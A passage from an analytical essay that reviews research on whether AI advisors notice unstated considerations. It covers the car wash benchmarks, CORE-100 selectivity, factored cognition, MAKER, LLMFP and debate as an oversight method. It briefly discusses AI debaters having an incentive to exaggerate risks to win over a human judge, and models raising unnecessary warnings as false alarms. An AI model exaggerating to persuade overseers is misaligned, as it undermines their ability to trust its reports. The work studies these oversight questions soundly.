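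The method, R3CON, has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the task. The model then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others and writes a new summary. R3CON withholds the model's earlier summary of that document because it might mislead the model. In the second round, the model can identify the corpse as the captain. It then designs a suitable structure, here a record of deaths with their causes and the evidence, fills it in from the original documents, and uses it to answer the question.

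R3CON was the only one of ten systems compared to find all 13 victims. Another system, which kept a running memory, had dropped the sailors' deaths from it before reaching the evidence that Dracula was on board. On two sets of questions about large document collections, R3CON beat the best other system by about 20 and 8 percentage points. It also beat systems that used a model with 35 billion weights, while using one with 4 billion or 9 billion, depending on the test. The researchers tested their own method, so independent results would be welcome, but the gains suggest that organising information around the task can partly make up for a smaller model.

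The second reading helps because a fact may look irrelevant until we know another one. It works best when at least one of the two facts looks relevant by itself. The log obviously concerned deaths, so its first summary could show why the newspaper mattered. If two documents matter only in combination, both first summaries may leave out the connecting fact, and the second reading may then miss it too.

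Theologitis and colleagues also avoid the full relevance problem, because their system reads every document three times, twice to summarise it and once to fill in the structure. This is a sensible use of computing power when the collection is finite and contains the answer. The road authority could give such a system all its files on the bridge and get an excellent account of them, but if no file mentions that the detour can flood, the warning still has to come from the model's weights.

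## Tests of whether models notice unstated considerations

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

The question spread quickly. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a follow-up evaluation, only five of 53 models answered it correctly in repeated trials.

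The car wash question is a good test of the relevance problem because it needs no specialist knowledge. Any large model's training data includes the fact that people take their cars to car washes. But the prompt gives a distance and leaves out where the car is, so the model has to supply an unstated fact and give it priority over the stated distance. Li and colleagues built three experiments around this difficulty.

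### Changing the distance

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so researchers can run the models themselves and read off the probability of each answer. Li and colleagues did this with seven models. For each prompt they calculated

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive s means that the model assigns a higher probability to walking than to driving. If s is 2, walking is about seven times as likely, because e² ≈ 7.4.

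The 18 prompts used six wordings for each of three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Six of the seven models preferred driving on only 9 of their combined 108 prompts. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred it on 16 of 18.

The tyre question is a poor one. Driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel, and elsewhere the same study uses a flat tyre as its example of a reason not to drive. A good advisor might suggest taking the wheel off or calling a mechanic, but the models could only choose between walking and driving.

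On the other two questions, GPT-OSS-120B seems to be the only model that understood that the car has to come too. The researchers checked this by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to buy coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that had grasped the point about the car would prefer driving to the car wash by about the same margin at every distance. None of the seven did. In each of them, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop. Two of the models show the pattern:

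| Model | Errand | s at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which the model prefers driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Coffee | 8.4 | 5 km |
| Qwen3-32B | Car wash | 4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Coffee | 0.9 | 500 m |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Car wash | −2.1 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowers s by 3.5 in Qwen3-32B and by 3.0 in GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B gets the right answer and Qwen3-32B doesn't, even though the change has no more effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Its preference for walking is so weak for any errand that a modest drop in s is enough to change its answer.

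Li and colleagues conclude that the unstated constraint influences the models' decision but does not determine it. The models respond to the fact that the errand involves a car, but they treat it as one drawback of walking, which a short enough distance can outweigh. In fact, it makes walking pointless at any distance. This suggests that a model can include a consideration in its frame and still misjudge how it bears on the decision.

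A model can score well and still show the same pattern. In another experiment, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper business that could not provide the service the customer needed. Five of six models avoided that business at every price, but the strength of their preference still rose and fell with the price.

For these results, the researchers scored single-word answers immediately after the question, so the models could not reason in writing first. The results describe how the answers vary but not the computation that produces them.

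### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and ran each of them ten times on 14 models, this time with free-form answers. A language model graded the answers, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it about 90% of the time. In 142 of the prompts an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. The average scores on these depended heavily on the kind of condition:

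| Unstated condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The service must be on offer | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

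Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60% of these prompts right and Llama 4 Scout 29%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91%. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the same tempting detail, such as a car wash that was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy fell from 84% with the weakest version to 76% with the middle one and 70% with the strongest.

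It is unclear why presence is so hard. One possible reason is that people write about closed shops and heavy sofas, which cause trouble, but find it too obvious to write that you must bring your car to the car wash.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

"Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but a model that recommends driving everywhere would also give it. We can distinguish the two cases by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that recommended driving because the car has to be there to be washed will now recommend walking.

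Li and colleagues' third experiment, CORE-100, consists of 100 such pairs, selected from 141 candidate scenarios. The two versions of a scenario differ by one small edit that removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in both versions and the edit reversed it. Ten models then chose between two labelled actions, seven times for each version.

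Call the action that respects the constraint, such as driving, the constrained action. Let p₁ be the rate at which a model chooses it when the constraint holds, and p₀ the rate when the constraint does not hold. The model's selectivity is

S = p₁ − p₀

The miss rate is 1 − p₁ and the false alarm rate is p₀. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has p₁ = p₀ = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always recommends walking, or chooses between the two at random, also has a selectivity of 0.

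| | Constrained action when the constraint holds | Constrained action when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The other five models had selectivities between 0.64 and 0.83, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the same ratings used to choose which pairs to keep. A new group of people would probably disagree more often.

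Most tests of this kind contain only the half of each pair in which the constraint holds. On that half Claude Opus 4.6 is perfect and ranks first, but it drops to fourth once the other half counts too. The size of the error is easy to work out. Accuracy over both halves is ½(p₁ + 1 − p₀), and subtracting this from p₁ gives

½[p₀ − (1 − p₁)]

which is half the difference between the false alarm rate and the miss rate. For Claude Opus 4.6 this is ½(0.18 − 0) = 0.09, so a score of 100% on one half corresponds to 91% on both. All ten models had more false alarms than misses, and so testing only one half flatters every one of them.

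False alarms were about equally common for every kind of constraint, at 19 to 28% on average, but misses again occurred mostly when an object had to be present. In those cases GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time, but it made no mistakes when any other kind of constraint held. When asked how to get across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence items. The original question is famous, so newer models may have done better because they learned from jokes about it.

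The researchers also tested a version of each scenario that stated the missing fact, for instance that the couch was far too heavy to carry. They compared this with adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Stating the fact raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, but it made little difference to models that seldom missed the constraint without it. Llama 4 Scout could evidently use the fact once it was stated, but an advisor has to mention such facts unprompted.

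Selectivity gives equal weight to both halves of a pair, but in real decisions the two cases may not be equally common or equally important. Suppose that a constraint like these holds in 50 of 1,000 decisions and that the rates in the table still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 would have no misses and 0.18 × 950 = 171 false alarms, while DeepSeek R1 would have 2 misses and 114 false alarms. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, DeepSeek R1 is the better advisor. If a miss does more than 28.5 times as much harm, Claude Opus 4.6 is better despite its lower selectivity, provided that people keep reading its warnings after getting 171 unnecessary ones.

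CORE-100 has other limits. A language model drafted the scenarios, which are all in English and about everyday matters. The researchers also dropped candidate scenarios with disputable constraints, including several medical ones, though serious decisions often depend on such constraints. The answers date from July 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

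If a model has learned the missing fact, the right instruction might get the model to use it. Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by an amount that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04.

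A more specific instruction had a worse effect. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1's false alarm rate rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy barely changed on prompts where the constraint held, so a test using only that half of each pair would have missed the harm.

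On the 500 earlier prompts, the instruction to list necessary conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten trials from 66% to 75%. On the pairs, the same instruction hardly changed GPT-5.4's misses and raised its false alarm rate by 5 points. The two tests differ in format, scoring and scenarios, so Li and colleagues don't attribute the different results to any one cause.

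Graders can make the same mistake. When the researchers told a language model what constraint a scenario was about and asked it to grade answers to the version without that constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the rubric left out the constraint, the model made no errors. A test writer with a particular hazard in mind could easily reward warnings about it even in scenarios where it is absent.

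These findings bear on two small studies of the car wash question by the independent researcher Heejin Jo. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a template called STAR, taken from job interview advice. The model had to describe the situation, task, action and result before making a recommendation. It correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials with the template and in none of 20 without it. When the prompt instead supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 trials.

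The template seems to help because it makes the model state the task. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described getting the person there. Once the goal is written down, attention can draw on it like any other text. Including the relevant facts in the prompt helped much less than requiring the model to state the task.

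The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the template worked less well inside a longer prompt. Jo switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with the original ten-line prompt the template now succeeded in all 100 trials. Inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines of instructions, the same template succeeded in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

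Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state a conclusion before it works through the template. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, which is all a hurried reader would have seen. It then filled in the template, noticed that the car had to be there, and recommended driving instead.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, an odd role for discussing a car wash. Jo did not try Sonnet 4.6 without any template either, so we can't tell how many of the 100 correct answers were due to the template. Both studies also use a single question, and the right answer is always "drive". The template might have produced "drive" for the gift card too.

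Despite these gaps, the practical warning for developers of AI advisors still holds. A method that gets a model to notice unstated facts in a short test may stop working when combined with a finished product's other instructions, so developers need to test the whole product and retest it when the instructions change.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A model can notice a consideration and still fail to act on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, each hidden among details that invite calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. They use "salience bias" to mean the tendency to work on prominent details, especially numbers, while overlooking something the task depends on.

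The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the twelve models were below 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst when a tool lacked a necessary property, at 30%, while GPT-5.5 did better on those requests than on any other kind, at 53%. How well an advisor handles one kind of hidden problem may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it handles another.

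Wu and colleagues tried candidate requests on a strong model, rewrote the ones it handled too easily, and kept those that made it fail, so 54.8% shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary use. They acknowledge that the test exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur. Because every request is impossible, the test also doesn't measure how often the same models would object to sensible requests.

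In some answers, a model mentioned the problem and then did what the user asked anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this in 44% of cases and refused in 27%, so it complied in about three-fifths of the cases in which it noticed the problem. Wu and colleagues report 86%, but they exclude cases in which the model spotted the problem at once and refused.

The researchers then returned to the cases of this kind from four models. When they revealed the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. That conclusion fits these cases, in which the models had already mentioned the problem. But the researchers did not run the same test on answers that showed no sign of noticing it, which made up 31% of Claude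 Opus 4.7's answers and 60% of DeepSeek R1's.

Models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. A road authority might ask for the cheapest way to close a bridge and attach pages of traffic counts and costs to help. If the result carries over to advice, those pages could make the model less likely to mention that the detour floods.

### Two tests based on the classical problems

In Oka's test of 13 models, the prompt lists every fact and the model sorts them. The scoring is a further weakness. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, on six qualities such as flexibility and clarity of explanation. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, GPT-4o 47 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41, while the smallest open models scored close to zero. There was no answer key, so the scores show little more than that large models in 2025 could write a sensible-looking plan.

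Wu and Liu (2025) studied something closer to the technical frame problem. They gave models descriptions of simple worlds, such as blocks on a table or crates in depots, and asked what would be true after a series of actions. Their method, ProRAC, makes a model update its description of the world after each action. This usually helped the stronger models, and all three models tested reached 100% on the easiest set of problems.

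The errors that remained match old problems in AI. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action had not affected, or failed to update one that it had. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, which logicians call the ramification problem. For example, after lifting one block off another, it failed to record that the lower block was now clear. Models also invented extra conditions and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to this error, which resembles the false alarms in CORE-100.

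Wu and Liu describe these errors without counting them, and they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models. Their prompts also state all the rules of each small world, so mistakes there come from losing track of information in the prompt rather than from failing to consider something unstated, such as a flood.

### Advice on serious decisions

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) concerns the kind of advice for which the argument matters most. It is an exploratory note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and its author spent only a couple of days on it. The author wrote four requests for advice, described how a good advisor would answer each, and compared these descriptions with the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

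In one request, the head of an AI company says the safety team has found worrying but inconclusive behaviour in a new model. The team wants to pause development, but two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. The author hoped for a reply that questioned this description. It would point out that the company has other options, such as pausing for 90 days with set criteria or talking to its competitors, and that the rumours could be wrong. It would also mention that people tend to overrate their own company's safety culture, and that perhaps one person should not make the decision alone. The author called the actual answers "fairly bad". They mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and seldom questioned how the user was making the decision.

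A request about dividing computing power between research teams had a similar result. The author thought the detail in the attached document distracted the assistants from the larger question of whether to settle something so important in a single meeting. This is only an impression, but it fits Wu and colleagues' finding about numbers.

The assistants did a little better on another request, in which an aide to a US senator asked which two or three of a dozen health bills to support, based on whether they could pass and whether voters would like them. One bill concerned pandemic preparedness. A couple of the assistants mentioned how much good that bill could do, but only in passing. The author wanted them to raise this openly as a consideration outside the aide's criteria.

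These requests go beyond CORE-100 because they leave the options open. McCarthy's traveller who asks about a bridge finds an option the puzzle left out, and the author wanted the assistants to do the same for the head of the company. But there were only four cases, and one person chose the requests, wrote the ideal answers and judged the results. None of the four was a control, such as a well-prepared decision that the user had good reason to settle quickly. The ideal reply to the head of the company makes around a dozen suggestions, and the note provides no way to measure how many would be false alarms.

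The author is aware of the danger and includes draft guidance for AI developers in the note. It says that an assistant should raise more when the stakes are higher and hold back if the user would find the point preachy or irrelevant. It also suggests asking whether the user would, now or in hindsight, thank the assistant for a new way of looking at the question. This is sensible, but following it requires good judgement about relevance, so the guidance describes what a good advisor does without explaining how to build one.

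The tests are evidence that broad knowledge does not guarantee good advice. Every model that recommended walking to the car wash had information about what a car wash is for. This is consistent with step 4 of the argument, which claims only that broad knowledge is necessary. But the tests weaken the case for replacing a list with a general model where a list would be enough. A program with the single rule that whatever needs servicing must go to the place that services it would never overlook the need to bring the car, though the rule would not cover closed shops or heavy sofas.

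They also make the word "reliably" in step 3 easier to test. The road authority could give an advisor two descriptions of its bridge that differ only in whether the detour runs beside a river or along a dry ridge. An advisor that has taken floods into account should recommend half closure for the river and full closure for the ridge. The engineers' rule of thumb, to keep a road partly open whenever possible, gives half closure both times, so it would get full marks on the river version but have a selectivity of zero.

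## Dividing a decision into smaller questions

A designer can accept that good advice draws on facts from many domains but deny that any one system needs all of them. The road authority could use one program to assess whether the detour can carry the traffic, another to estimate how often the river floods, and a third to determine how ambulances reach the hospital, then combine the answers. Each program would need only information about its own subject. If the advice turned out badly, the authority could check each answer to find the mistake.

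Division also makes a good plan much easier to find. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an essay on how to split up research problems, points out that division lets degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. Forty yes-or-no choices make over a trillion possible plans, but as separate questions they have only 80 possible answers in total. This works only if the best answer to each question doesn't depend on the answers to the others.

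If the reply succeeds, step 5 of the argument fails, because a system could give reliable advice without containing a general world model.

### Limiting what workers see or what they know

Factored cognition is the idea that people can divide a hard intellectual task into small pieces and give each piece to a different worker. Ought, a non-profit research group, developed it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sat on its board. In the version Ought (2018) presented, a worker receives a question and an empty workspace. The worker can answer the question, take notes, or ask sub-questions, and each sub-question goes to another worker with a separate workspace. A worker might have only 15 minutes, and sees none of the others' work except their answers to his sub-questions. The answers pass upwards until the first worker can answer the original question.

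Ought hoped that machines could learn to imitate these small steps, which people could inspect and approve. Christiano uses the term "amplification" for giving a question-answerer copies of itself as assistants. If every worker asks two sub-questions, 20 levels of assistants need about a million workers at the bottom. He therefore proposed training a fast model to imitate the answers of a small tree of workers, then using copies of that model as the assistants in the next tree.

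In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* ("MDL" stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) limits what the workers know. He imagines that engineers have an AI system that can improve other AI systems, although nobody understands what it contains. They use it to produce the smallest system that can still learn well. Making the system small removes knowledge it doesn't need in order to learn. For example, it can learn a language without a built-in dictionary, which would take up a lot of room and is easy to add later. The engineers then teach each copy one subject and record what they taught it. They can also reset a copy after every task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge from its work.

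Drexler builds larger systems out of these specialists. In his engineering example, one specialist discusses requirements with the client in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal specification. Others generate designs or test them in simulation. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft could be far better than any human engineer while knowing nothing about politics or geophysics.

Ought's workers see little of the problem, but as people they bring general knowledge of the world to every question. If asked whether a riverside road can take extra traffic, a worker might well mention that it floods every February. Drexler's specialists couldn't do this, so his proposal is the real challenge to step 5. Factored cognition with human workers mainly tests whether people can manage without seeing the whole problem.

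### Who chooses the questions

Somebody has to decide which questions to ask. If nobody asks about floods, the river specialist never takes part, and the system has the same gap as a list that omits floods.

Drexler remarks that "decomposing tasks into narrower subtasks is itself a specialty", but it is an unusual one because it needs the broad but shallow knowledge that step 5 requires. A system dividing up a decision about a bridge repair will consult a river specialist only if it knows that rivers can close roads, and a hospital planner only if it knows that closed roads delay ambulances. Engineering firms can often manage without this knowledge because they have divided similar projects into structures, electronics and so on many times before. Like a good checklist, a standard division reliably covers familiar questions but can miss new ones.

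Ought suggests using the system itself to decide how to divide a question. Workers can first ask "What approach should we take?" and then ask for the result of following that approach. They can also ask how to look for an approach, and more effort at this level might improve the division a great deal. But the workers who answer these questions still have to know what might matter. This is the same regress that Dreyfus described, and it stops at whatever the workers already know.

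A sensible set of questions can also miss a problem that appears only when two answers are combined. One worker reports that the detour can handle the diverted traffic. Another reports that the river often floods in winter. Both are right and neither sees a problem, because the first was thinking about lanes and junctions and the second didn't know about the detour. Whoever combines the answers has to notice that the detour might flood.

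With 20 sub-questions, there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of answers and 1,140 groups of three. A computer could check them all. Suppose one of these 1,330 combinations contains a real conflict, and the checker wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The authority would receive about 27 false alarms along with the real warning, which is tolerable for a large project. But the checker needs broad knowledge even if the workers don't, because it has to recognize how floods affect roads and how both affect hospitals. Its job is still easier than an ordinary advisor's, since it is given the facts it has to connect.

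A checker can notice a conflict between the workers' answers only if the workers mention the details that reveal it. A worker asked about traffic may answer "adequate" and leave out that the road runs beside a river. Suppose revealing the conflict takes one detail from each of two workers. If each has an independent 30% chance of including theirs, the checker gets both details only 9% of the time. Longer answers would help, but they would give everyone more to read, so dividing the decision would save less work.

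One sceptic compares factored cognition to a meeting at which each person presents a report and then leaves. Some knowledge may become useful only when a later speaker raises a point, and by then the person who has it is gone. A second round could bring them back. R3CON found Dracula's victims this way, by rereading each document alongside summaries of the others. If each of the 20 workers read the other 19 answers, two workers would consider each pair of answers, and the river worker might notice the word "riverside". But a specialist who knew only about rivers might still not object, because at least one of the two workers has to know something about the other's subject.

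Designers can also keep questions together when the answers affect each other. Drexler's aircraft specialist, for example, handles structure, heat and airflow jointly. This is good practice when engineers already know what interacts, but it doesn't help with an interaction nobody has thought of. Leaving geophysics out of the curriculum is safer for an aircraft designer than for a bridge advisor.

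### Experiments with people

Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell good arguments from bad. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, supported by quotations from the review. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to be valid, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

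Judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. With the full case and the best settings for combining their estimates, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. This is better than guessing, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and accuracy was lower with most other settings. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

To study the mistakes, the researchers used a more ordinary setting, in which nine false claims passed. In eight of these cases, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film was political and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The judges failed to notice that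 no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics.

Other false claims passed because a quotation meant something different in context. Ought describes the pattern in terms of a claim S, a short quotation q and the full text t:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

For example, a quotation about "rich kids" from a film review made it seem likely that the film's activists were in high school, but elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate. A judge who saw only the quotation could reason well and still get the wrong answer, much as the traffic worker does.

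The study was small and exploratory, and Ought thought many of its steps were too complex, so simpler steps might have produced fewer errors. The experts were also building cases for claims they knew to be false, which an honest worker dividing a real decision wouldn't do. In other respects the test was easier than giving advice, because whoever divided the argument had read the whole review, which contained all the evidence. The road authority can't give anyone a text that contains everything relevant to its bridge.

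In another Ought experiment, people took turns working on a programming puzzle. Each had a few minutes to read the previous people's notes, make some progress, and add notes for the next person. In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, passed on a participant's account that people spent most of their time catching up and repeating earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

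Wentworth told this story in a deliberately one-sided attack on the idea that people can divide intellectual problems well. He thought anyone who had worked at a company would know better. For instance, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Another researcher agreed, based on his experience on engineering teams, where colleagues had to understand much of one another's work because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, but he objects to a strategy that needs every important problem to be divisible.

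Defenders replied that companies are a poor comparison because copies of one AI system would share the same aims, so they wouldn't compete for credit. The copies could also work out a good procedure once and reuse it everywhere, and they could far outnumber any company's staff. One defender had predicted that short relays would fail on hard puzzles, but would have been more hopeful if each person had half an hour. Wentworth answered that well-meaning teams of 20 also have plenty of trouble coordinating, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

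Shared aims would remove any motive for hiding a flood, but the traffic worker could still be unaware of one. A more promising option is for the authority to require workers to state what each answer depends on, so that "the detour is adequate" becomes "the detour is adequate as long as the road stays open". Somebody would then have a reason to ask what might close the road, but as with a vaguely worded list, answering that question takes broad knowledge.

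### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for dividing a problem into smaller ones. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks required 1,048,575. Leading models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail almost completely with more.

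MAKER makes a fresh call to a small language model for every move. The model sees the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. To catch errors, MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the chance that the correct answer wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

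A model that is right 99% of the time can be expected to go wrong after about 100 moves. Requiring a lead of four votes (k = 4) cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million, which gives about a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, was right more than 99% of the time, so a lead of three votes was enough, and MAKER made every move correctly. MAKER also threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

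MAKER therefore shows that workers with a very narrow view can complete an enormous task. But these workers don't have to work out which facts are relevant. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, and the position of the disks contains everything else a worker needs. *LEAD (2026)* tests the same one-move-at-a-time method on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Both puzzles have a complete description at every step, which a half-repaired bridge does not.

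Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and say that they tested only the former. For them, the central open question is whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps. In preliminary trials, models chose how to divide the task themselves, with promising results, but the task was multiplying large numbers, and its frame is also fixed in advance.

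Voting could even make omissions worse. The method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one, and this condition fails when most copies of a model overlook the same thing. In one of Jo's car wash experiments, the model was right in only 6 of 20 trials. If we take p as 0.3 and require a lead of three votes, the chance of the right answer falls to

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³) ≈ 0.07

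The minority who remembered the car would almost always lose.

Collecting every consideration that any copy mentions would be a better way to catch omissions. If each of ten independent copies has a 30% chance of mentioning the flood, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But this also collects irrelevant considerations. If there are 50 of these and each copy has a 5% chance of raising each one, the ten copies will raise about 20 between them, and something has to distinguish the flood from these.

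### A model that writes the problem for a solver

Another kind of division separates stating a problem from solving it. MIT News' *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* describes a system called LLMFP that does this. The user explains a problem in ordinary language, such as how a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasting facilities and three shops can meet a 23% rise in demand as cheaply as possible. A language model identifies the choices and constraints and writes them as a mathematical problem. A conventional optimisation program then computes the best plan.

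LLMFP solved an average of 85% of the problems across nine kinds of planning task, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The solver always gives the right answer to a correctly stated problem, so the remaining failures come from how the language model stated the problem. The researchers mention that a model might miss the constraint that the company can't ship a negative quantity of beans, because no person would think to say it.

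Suppose a shop needs 10 tonnes of coffee, and shipping costs 2 per tonne by one route and 5 by another. The solver has to minimise 2a + 5b, where a and b are the tonnes sent by each route and a + b = 10. The sensible answer is to send all 10 tonnes by the cheaper route, at a cost of 20. But if the problem omits the rule that b can't be negative, the solver can set a = 1,010 and b = −1,000, which gives a cost of −2,980. Lowering b further reduces the calculated cost without limit.

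LLMFP has a checking stage in which the language model examines the solution and repairs the statement of the problem. It should catch the negative coffee easily, since the plan is absurd. A flood missing from the problem statement is harder to catch because the resulting plan, to close the bridge fully and use the riverside road, looks normal. The solver will also report it as the best plan, which it is for the problem as stated.

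LLMFP is good evidence that much of the work in planning needs no world knowledge, since its solver has none. But the researchers used a language model, which has a great deal of world knowledge, to set up the problem for the solver. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) divide the work similarly in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*. Cognitive systems, which are programs built to reason and learn in a general way, usually need a person to turn a task into a form they can use. Wray and colleagues had language models do this instead, and an existing system then solved the problems by search and other general methods. They call the result preliminary.

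### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which has the better case. Debate looks like a natural way to fix a badly divided decision. If one system recommends full closure but relies on an unstated assumption about the river, the other can win by pointing this out.

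Debate also corrects a weakness in ordinary training, in which a rater may mark down a flood warning as a digression. In a debate, the system that raises the flood has both a chance and a reason to explain why it matters. The judge has an easier task than the debaters, since following an explanation of how a flood would cut off the detour takes less knowledge than thinking of the flood.

Ought's film experiment shows how much the result depends on the rules. The experts who wrote the rebuttals had read the whole review and could see that the claim about the Chinese ban was unsupported. But they could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that something was missing. Ought concluded that the experts should be able to make claims of their own. The experiment is also not a direct test of debate, because judges in a debate usually see the whole exchange, whereas Ought's judges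 saw only one step.

Even with good rules, an opponent can only raise what it knows. Two traffic specialists could argue about lanes and junctions without either mentioning the river, and two copies of a broad model may share a blind spot. Suppose each debater overlooks the flood 30% of the time. Both miss it 9% of the time if their oversights are independent, but 30% of the time if they always overlook the same things, in which case the second debater doesn't improve the chance of catching it. Debaters trained on different data might do better if at least one knows enough about rivers, roads and hospitals to see the connection.

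The choice of positions matters too. If one system has to defend full closure and the other half closure, neither gains much by suggesting a temporary bridge, although that might be the best option. The authority could fix this by letting the opponent propose any plan it can show to be better, but the opponent then has to find one among all possible plans.

An authority that wanted to keep most of its system narrow could combine these ideas. Specialists would answer the separate questions, a solver would compute the plan, and one opponent with broad knowledge could only raise objections, which people could examine before acting. The system would still need a general world model, but using it only to object seems safer than putting it in charge of the repair. However, since the opponent wins by persuading the judge, it would have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of a flood, and the river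 specialist might be the only one able to correct it.

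## Letting people supply the frame

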